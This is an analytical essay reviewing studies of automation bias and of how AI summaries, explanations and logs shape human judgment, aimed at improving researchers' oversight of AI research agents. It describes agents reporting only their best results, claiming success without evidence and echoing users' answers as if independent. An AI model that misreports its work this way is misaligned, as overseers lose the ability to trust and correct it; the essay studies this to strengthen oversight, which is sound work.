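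The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people from the group without one, in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, which is a small effect for one person. The comparison between the two summaries matters most for framing. Their readers' attitudes differed by 0.52 standard deviations, so the average reader of a benefits summary was more favourable than about 70 percent of those who read a harms summary.

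Xu and colleagues directly compared warning summaries with reassuring ones and found no significant difference in their persuasive effect. Although the lower rows suggest that only warnings change behaviour, the data are compatible with both kinds having a modest effect on intentions.

Placing the summary at the top of the page slightly increased its effect on attitudes, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. This fits the finding about product summaries, though the effect is much smaller. People can read a page of search results in any order, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled what each participant saw at each stage.

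This experiment is stronger than the one with 70 shoppers because it was large and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. It is less useful here because its summaries took sides by design. The benefits and harms summaries also contained different facts, so people may have responded to the information rather than its wording. In that respect, the experiment resembles selective reporting more than framing. An agent that describes three successful variants and omits five harmful ones gives its reader the equivalent of a benefits summary.

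Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI more. Familiarity with the issue did not reduce the effect of summaries of harms on attitudes. Researchers know their own field, which should protect them against summaries of benefits, but a researcher who hands a week of experiments to an agent presumably trusts it, which would make them more susceptible.

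AI text may influence writers as well as readers. Xu and colleagues cite research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes towards the position the suggestions favoured. That bias was also deliberate, but a researcher who drafts her discussion section with an AI assistant sees its wording while she is deciding what her results mean.

### Remembering what the summary got wrong

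In the experiments so far, people formed an opinion about something they had never seen. A researcher who supervises an agent has often watched some of its work, and may read its report a day or two later. Her memory of the work might protect her from being swayed by the report's framing.

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, released in September 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* explains that they modelled it on a well-known 1978 experiment on how misleading information changes people's memory of an event. Participants watched a 25-second animation of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign, depending on the version.

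Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a ChatGPT summary of the scene. Half read a version with the correct sign, and half read one with the wrong sign. The researchers then asked them which sign they had seen, telling them to answer from their memory of the video and not from the text. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, 83.6 percent of those who read the correct version answered correctly, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read the wrong one. The analysis covered 328 people.

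The 39-point difference is large, especially since participants had seen the scene themselves. But the accurate summary reminded people of the right answer, and some of them would have forgotten the sign without it. The 83.6 percent therefore overstates unaided memory, and the misleading summary may have changed fewer memories than the gap suggests. It is also hard to tell a changed memory from a missing one. Someone who no longer remembers the sign may fill in what she read the day after, and her answer will look the same as that of someone whose memory the text overwrote. TecnoAndroid's claim that more than half of the misled group came away with an implanted false memory is stronger than these figures support.

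For a researcher, though, the two explanations have the same consequence. If she checks an agent's report against her memory, and the report has already supplied part of that memory, the two will agree. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* makes this point about human oversight in general. A reviewer who reads the summary before going back to the recording may be less independent of it, which makes her check less useful.

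Telling people that an AI had written the text didn't help. Everyone read text from ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a professional human transcriber had. TecnoAndroid reports that, among those with the wrong sign, 46.3 percent answered correctly when they thought the author was an AI and 43.4 percent when they thought it was a person, a difference that was not significant. Such a label is only a general warning and doesn't identify which of the 21 sentences is wrong.

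The sign was a factual error that the researchers introduced deliberately. In a separate part of the study, they examined 20 ordinary summaries, made by asking ChatGPT and Gemini to describe the videos and include everything essential. All 20 contained errors. On average they omitted 51.6 percent of the central details, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The researchers did not test how these summaries affected participants' memory. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) conflates the two parts when it describes the models as inaccurate about the accident, "affecting what people recalled", because the effect on recall came from the error the researchers had introduced.

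An ordinary omission might well do less damage than a false detail. A text that names the wrong sign gives people something to remember in place of the right one, while a text that leaves out the collision doesn't deny that it happened. People who saw the collision would probably still remember it, and might distrust a summary that left it out. A researcher who never watched the video has no memory to check the summary against, and this is the more common situation when agents run experiments overnight.

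The most extreme results come from systems built to mislead. The MIT Media Lab found that chatbots that subtly inserted misinformation into a conversation produced significantly more false memories than misleading text did. This finding is relevant to sabotage and manipulation, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of a careless page written by a well-meaning agent.

### When the AI improves the decision

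Summaries can also influence readers for the better. Xu and colleagues note findings that people remember and learn more from a summarised text than from the full one. A researcher who reads a fair one-page summary of 20 variants may understand them better than one who gets lost in the log.

AI advice can reduce errors people make on their own. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. They faced four scenarios, each built around a known error of judgment, such as continuing a project because of what they had already spent on it. One group had no AI, one could click for AI advice, one saw the advice automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged reflection. The advice could reduce the errors, but how well it worked depended on the kind of error and the design of the AI.

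Researchers know the sunk cost fallacy well. After two weeks on penalty training, a researcher may not want to hear that the method doesn't work, and a plain report could help her stop. Readiness to follow an AI's account makes slanted reports harmful, but it would also make good reports useful. Experiments therefore need to measure both whether reports change people's judgments and whether they move those judgments away from what the evidence supports.

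### From shoppers to researchers

The effects could be weaker or stronger in researchers than in these participants. Researchers are trained to weigh evidence, and they lose time and money if they get it wrong. But a researcher reading about a new experiment often has nothing to compare the report with, whereas a shopper knows roughly what a good camera does. Expertise may not prevent the effects either. Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision.

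A direct test would give researchers different reports of the same results from the 20 variants of penalty training, then ask them to estimate the chance that the method works and to divide a computing budget between it and a rival. One group could read that three variants helped and another that seventeen did not, so any difference between their answers would be due to framing. A third group could read only about the best variant, to measure the effect of selective reporting, and a fourth could see just the table of scores.

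The experimenters could simulate the data so that they knew whether the method worked. They could then measure whether a report made people's judgments worse, which no study of product preferences can do. To study unintended steering, they would also need to use reports that agents had actually written, chosen at random rather than for their flaws.

Such an experiment is feasible but would need many participants. It would take about 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, like the one on attitudes in the search experiment. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy, but recruiting that many machine learning specialists is hard. About 60 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.52, the gap between the two one-sided summaries. Fewer people would be needed if each researcher judged several reports on different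 experiments, which could be done as long as no one saw two versions of the same report.

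## Automation bias among trained professionals

Most of the evidence on whether expertise protects readers comes from medicine, where doctors already work with automated advice and researchers can check the doctors' answers against a known diagnosis. There is much less evidence about scientists. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, writes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

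### Counting abandoned answers

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts judge the same 20 tissue images twice. The experts first estimated by eye what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen.

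Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 AI-aided judgments, or about 7 percent, an expert switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In 29 others, an expert gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the experts' average error fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points with the AI's help.

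Some of the 38 may be due to chance. An expert who estimates 28 percent could easily estimate 23 percent two weeks later even without AI, and no group in the study judged the images twice without it.

The 7 percent is also a poor measure of how well experts resist bad advice. In many of the 560 judgments, the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the AI's advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to isolate the cases in which it could. In that study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these (35 percent) the physician switched to a wrong answer. Those 17 were only 2 percent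 of all 736 decisions. A hospital choosing a system might care most about the 2 percent, but the 35 percent is the better measure of whether expertise protects people when the AI is wrong.

### Missing what the system leaves out

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the agent in the honesty example reports a wrong score and the researcher believes it, she makes an error of commission. If the agent leaves out the five variants that made the model less honest and she doesn't look for them, she makes an error of omission.

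Omission matters more for summaries because a reader can check a false statement, but nothing on the page points to what is missing. The pathologists could also see the whole image when they read the AI's estimate, whereas someone with a one-page report sees only what the agent selected. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), people who tire of searching through images or text may look only at the parts an AI has highlighted. A summary does not include the other parts.

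To measure these errors, researchers have to compare what people find with and without the system, because counting the answers people abandon for wrong advice doesn't capture them well. They have made this comparison for software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Requarth describes a study in which 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without such software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it.

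The software's omissions are a plausible explanation. If it doesn't mark a faint cancer, a reader who would have found the cancer without help may be reassured by the missing mark. A weaker reader would probably have missed that cancer anyway, so the omission makes less difference. But six people is a very small group, and if the researchers ranked the readers by their unaided results, some of the top six would also have done worse the second time by chance.

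### Doctors with faulty advice

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for errors of commission among physicians who could consult ChatGPT-4o. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the six cases.

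Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 percent. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The course didn't make the physicians immune to faulty advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the faulty advice was worse than none.

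More experience seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They thought they were using a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

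| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect. The gaps overstate the harm from incorrect suggestions compared with having no AI, because the correct suggestions presumably helped.

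Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance was about 0.5, and experts with more than 15 years of experience scored roughly 0.18 lower than those with less than five. But people who rely less on an AI also benefit less when it is right.

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw the AI's answers. They adopted a correct answer in 64 percent of the cases where they had been wrong. If they kept responding to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the AI would help them as long as it was right more than about 57 percent of the time. On the questions that three physicians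 rated, it was right about seven times in eight. If half of its answers had been wrong, as in the trial in Pakistan, responding the same way would have lowered their accuracy.

### Experts at their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche argue that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. Among the studies they surveyed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who did tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts but gave them tasks that weren't part of their jobs. Where experts did tasks from their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and the four others found none. (Five, two and three make ten, so one of the survey's counts is off.)

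It is reasonable to be cautious about applying results from shoppers to scientists. But counting studies doesn't measure the size of an effect, and a small study can easily miss a real one. Reading mammograms is ordinary work for radiologists, yet wrong suggestions badly misled those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Some professionals rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure, but it didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect.

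Harmful switches were less common in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists made a harmful switch to its answer in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2 percent of all observations and about 10 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 35 percent in the dermatology study.

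*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes the trial that most resembles reading an agent's report. Some specialists had a chatbot's report when they saw patients and others did not. A program used to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's content. That seems fair as a claim about wholesale copying, but these tests could have missed a modest influence. The doctors also talked to and examined the patients, so they didn't depend on the report.

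### Effort, time pressure and accountability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on how working conditions affect people who check AI output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The participants were crowd workers, not professionals, but the task resembles checking the numbers in an agent's report.

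Some participants only had to mark figures they thought were wrong, while others also had to enter the correct figure. The extra step made people less likely to mark figures as wrong, so they missed more errors. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of engagement, but omits that these participants also rejected fewer correct figures and that their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. In a fuller statistical analysis, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

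The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Research agents' reports can contain similar errors, such as a real number from the wrong run or a correct score with the wrong interpretation. If researchers resemble these participants, they will catch numbers from the wrong run much more often than wrong interpretations.

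People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct figures. This difference may have other causes, since nobody can assign attitudes at random. Fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes to AI.

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but it had no clear effect. The bonus was only £0.75, and money is a poor substitute for accountability, such as a doctor's responsibility for a patient or a researcher's need to defend her conclusions to colleagues. Ziadeh and Knoche's contrast between crowd workers and professionals suggests that such accountability makes people check more carefully, but the two groups also differ in knowledge. To isolate the effect of accountability, researchers would have to tell some randomly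 chosen experts that they will have to justify their decisions.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the pathologists only ten seconds per image for half of the images. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 judgments both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure that time pressure made the errors larger.

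The results for all the images are more reliable. The study modelled each final answer as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Researchers are more likely to face a backlog of unread reports than a ten-second limit, and a backlog could have a different effect.

### Judging first

One possible remedy is for people to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people who did this relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. The results of a randomised trial were less encouraging.

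*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their answers, showed them to the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise. Physicians who judged first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's opinion and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 was not significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

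Judging first may still be useful. The AI alone scored 87 percent, and when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them hold on to their own answers can lower their accuracy. The researchers also planted no errors in its advice, so the trial was a poor test of whether judging first protects against bad advice.

Physicians who judged first also took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six people who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent.

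In the same trial, Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but unexpectedly, it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and 3 percent of the time when it had not. Physicians could easily mistake the AI's repetition of their own diagnoses for independent agreement, so the AI should also answer before it sees theirs.

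People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's may still defer to it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, but they abandoned correct answers in 35 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. A written answer at least lets people see that they changed their minds and ask themselves why.

Another approach is to tell readers which pieces of advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than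 the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit may be small or substantial. A green light on a faulty recommendation could make a physician less careful, and the average score would not show this.

General knowledge about AI appears to help less. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT on questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

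### From diagnosis to research

All of these medical experiments had a standard for judging which answers were good. Research often lacks one, so if a researcher changes her mind after reading an agent's report, nobody may be able to tell whether the change was a correction or a mistake.

Psychologists' "weight of advice" can still measure how far the report moved her. It is (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). Suppose she gives penalty training a 30 percent chance of working, the report implies 80 percent, and she settles on 60. The weight is 30 / 50, or 0.6. If her first answer and the advice were independent and equally good, a weight of about 0.5 would be reasonable. But an agent's report also contains new results, and a researcher who hasn't seen any should often change her estimate a lot. A high weight is therefore evidence of automation bias only if a different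 report of the same results would have moved her less.

A doctor can study a case before she reads the AI's diagnosis, but a researcher may have nothing to judge until the agent has run the experiment. She can still write down beforehand what she expects and which results would make her drop the method. If she had predicted that penalty training would help in most variants, she would have a reason to ask how many it helped. She could also draw her own conclusion from a plain table of scores before opening the agent's report. Keeping her prediction from the agent would be sensible, since the agent might otherwise echo it. These are untested adaptations of judging first, a remedy that has had mixed results in medicine.

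A diagnostic experiment also fixes the question in advance, so the doctors all know they are looking for a diagnosis. Researchers have to choose their questions, and Requarth argues that AI can influence what seems worth thinking about even when a person rejects all of its suggestions. A researcher could correctly reject every claim in a report on penalty training and still spend the afternoon thinking about penalties.

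## Does access to the raw data help?

In the honesty example, the laboratory made the run log available and left the researcher to open it herself. It could also have directed her to the relevant part of the log, for example by linking the 76 percent figure to the run that produced it. Or it could have required her to check a sample of the runs before acting on the report.

Outside the laboratory, readers often don't have the raw data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reader with only the code can repeat an experiment but can't tell how many times the agent ran it before reporting a result.

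### An article, a passage or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an AI's errors when given different kinds of supporting material. The participants, 162 members of the American public, saw tables of details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles about threatened animals. Each table listed a study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

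About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it invent plausible errors. For instance, one article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest losses from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35 percent.

Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third of the participants could consult the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a keyword-matching program had ranked most relevant. The rest saw only an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rows, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

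| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read AI explanations were much worse at catching errors. Their overall accuracy was similar only because they accepted nearly every correct answer, and most of the answers were correct. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had responded the same way, the explanation group would have been right 69 percent of the time and the other two groups 82 percent. If only a tenth had been wrong, the explanation group would have scored highest. A laboratory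 whose agents are usually right could therefore choose the method with which people miss the most errors if it compared the three methods by overall accuracy.

Participants didn't seem to notice the problem. Average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, from 4.1 out of 7 with the full article to 5.4 with the explanations.

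The researchers asked the explaining AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told participants that a different AI from the one that answered would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The AI still objected to some wrong answers, and the researchers kept those explanations. So the experiment mostly tested an advocate that participants took for a checker. An AI with neutral instructions might have done less damage. But an agent that explains its own result is also more like an advocate than a checker, so the finding is relevant to ordinary research reports.

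Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer, although Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. People with passages also scored lower than those with the full article, but that difference could be due to chance. The conclusion of a research report usually draws on many results, so it is more like a summary than a short fact.

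The passages look like a good compromise when the AI's answer is false. They saved time, and participants accepted the fewest wrong answers with them. The program found them by searching for the words of the AI's answer, which works for a false answer because the article probably discusses the same subject and contradicts it. The search works much less well when the answer leaves something out. A similar search based on the penalty-training report would bring up the log of the winning variant, which would confirm the 76 percent. The researchers wrote the wrong answers as false statements rather than true but incomplete ones, so the experiment did not test whether any method helps people notice an omission.

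These participants had no stake in the data, and a professional might check more carefully. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the results apply to people who look at the evidence. They can't show how many people would look at it.

### Reading an agent's log

A run log is harder to read than a news article. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks on the web. The agent's log describes each action in words and includes screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

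In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

Another participant ordered food and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained two. A log includes what the agent wrote about its actions as well as a record of what happened. Someone who reads only the agent's messages may find the same mistakes as in the final report, so the outputs and screenshots are better evidence.

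For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the log: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. However, each design was used with different tasks, so some designs may have had errors that were easier to catch.

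People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Readers of a research report can easily make the same mistake. "Trained 20 variants and scored each on an honesty test" describes a sensible method, but readers can't tell from it whether the agent carried out each step properly.

The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

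| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two answers out of 48. The averages in the paper suggest that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new interface. So the new interface didn't help them catch more errors, though it made them more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. All of these estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

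The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's log, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met. This may have contributed to the false confidence. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new design's benefit, since a researcher usually can't repeat a week of training runs to check a report.

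Links to the evidence were also little help to one participant who wondered whether the agent had searched thoroughly. "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," the participant said. The researcher with the penalty-training report has the same difficulty, because a link beside the 76 percent would only let her confirm that the number is correct.

### How often people look

In the second Microsoft study, the complete log was on the screen beside each summary. Participants consulted it 14 times in 105 reviews (a total inferred from the published figures), and only half of the participants used its text at all. Their only task was to decide whether the answer was correct, so people with other work to do may well check the log less often. In the third study, where the new interface linked directly to the log, every participant used its text at some point. Better links can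 evidently get people to open the log, though they may still miss the error in it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers experienced with coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning. The few who monitored it mostly skimmed.

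They paid more attention to the finished work, but often relied on substitutes for reading it. Some checked the plan they had agreed on with the agent and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Several trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

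But one developer read and approved every line of serious software, and others reviewed code for existing products much more strictly than prototypes. These accounts are also self-reported and come from a small group that mostly gave agents short tasks. Agents now handle longer tasks, which leave more to read and probably make shortcuts more tempting.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems right because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the shortcuts are riskier in research than in programming. A developer can at least run tests on the code, but no test can show a researcher whether she has interpreted a score correctly. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence when their reports agreed. In research, the agents could agree because they share an assumption.

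### Checking a random sample

A researcher who can read only a few logs can still learn a lot by drawing them at random. Suppose an agent has completed thousands of runs and 5 percent contain a serious fault, such as training on the wrong data. The chance that one randomly drawn log is fault-free is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* logs are fault-free is 0.95 to the power of *n*. For 59 logs, this is just under 5 percent, so her chance of drawing at least one faulty run is just over 95 percent.

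| Share of runs with a fault | Logs needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Once there are thousands of runs, the number of logs people need to read hardly depends on the total. It is 59 for both 5,000 and 500,000 runs, which makes sampling attractive when agents produce more runs every month and people read no faster. Smaller collections need fewer, such as 45 logs for 100 runs when five are faulty.

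If she finds no fault in 59 logs, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of the runs are faulty, but not that all of them are sound. This assumes that she recognises every fault she sees, and the participants in the last Microsoft study caught only about half of the wrong answers. If she also catches half, and 5 percent of the runs are faulty, she has a 78 percent chance of finding a fault in 59 logs and needs to read 119 for a 95 percent chance. Those participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer. At that speed, she would need almost four hours to read 59 logs, and the log of a training run could take much longer to read than that of a web search.

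A much smaller sample would have helped with the penalty-training report. Only three of the 20 variants scored higher than the original model, so any five variants must include at least two that didn't help. There is also an 81 percent chance that five random variants include one that made the model less honest. (If she only wants the scores, of course, she can look at all 20.)

The sampled logs should include some of the model's answers as well as its scores. Finding problems that the scores don't show may be the best reason to look at raw data. For example, if the winning copy keeps answering "I don't know", a researcher will probably notice after reading 20 of its answers, but could never learn this from the score alone.

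The calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to be picked, so the agent must not choose the sample, even if it has no wish to mislead. An agent asked for a few representative logs may well pick runs that finished cleanly and are easy to explain, much as it led its report with the best variant. Suppose that only 1 percent of those tidy runs are faulty, compared with 5 percent of all runs. A sample of 59 tidy runs would then have only a 45 percent chance of including a faulty one. A researcher who found no faults in that sample would wrongly think she had checked the experiment as a whole.

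The list of runs to sample from shouldn't come from the agent either, because any run the agent leaves off can't be sampled. The computing system's record of jobs is a safer source. It is also better to draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care over the runs that someone will read.

Random checks are good at finding common faults but not rare ones. A random sample of 59 runs will almost certainly miss a single bad run among 10,000, which hardly matters unless that run produced the main result. A sensible rule would be to always open the run that produced the main result and choose the others at random.

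Requiring people to check doesn't ensure that they check well. The CSIRO experiment came close to making checking compulsory, since the researchers excluded participants who hadn't looked at the material. Even so, participants who had the full article accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

A random sample gives a reader an idea of how reliable an agent's runs are in general. To check a particular sentence in a report, she needs to know which run or file it came from. Several research groups have proposed keeping a ledger that ties each claim to its evidence. *ScientistOne* proposes a standard that requires every claim to lead back through a recorded chain to a source, such as an execution log or a measurement for a reported score. The standard applies equally to papers by people and by machines.

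*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports an accuracy improvement of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. In an ordinary log, the claim may be somewhere in a long message and the evidence in a separate file. If the system stores claims as separate records, a reviewer can search for the unsupported or contradicted ones and open the evidence for only those, which would save her most of the reading.

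A system can also refuse to report claims that have no evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Ruiying Chen, 2025) describes one that uses two checks. Before a task starts, the agent must specify what would prove success, such as a run number, certain files and an acceptable range for each score. Three AI agents must approve this list, and they reject vague entries like "to be generated". After the task, a program checks the experiment database to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that the files are there. Claims that pass go into a ledger with the run number and the evidence.

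Using the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Chen tested the system against two simpler versions on eight small machine-learning tasks. With instructions alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, and the database contained evidence for none. With only the check after the task, Chen counted two of the eight claims as false. With both checks, seven tasks passed, the first check blocked the eighth, and there were no false claims. The two checks added about 8 percent to the running time.

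The fall from 100 to 25 to 0 percent is less impressive than it looks. In the version with instructions alone, recording runs in the database was optional, so some of the work that lacks evidence may have been done but not recorded. In the version with one check, Chen says the check correctly blocked both false claims, so neither should have reached a report. The paper also gives the number of tasks verified in that version as five in one place and six in another. Each version attempted each task once. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run either exists or doesn't, but an agent may record its work on one attempt and fail to on the next.

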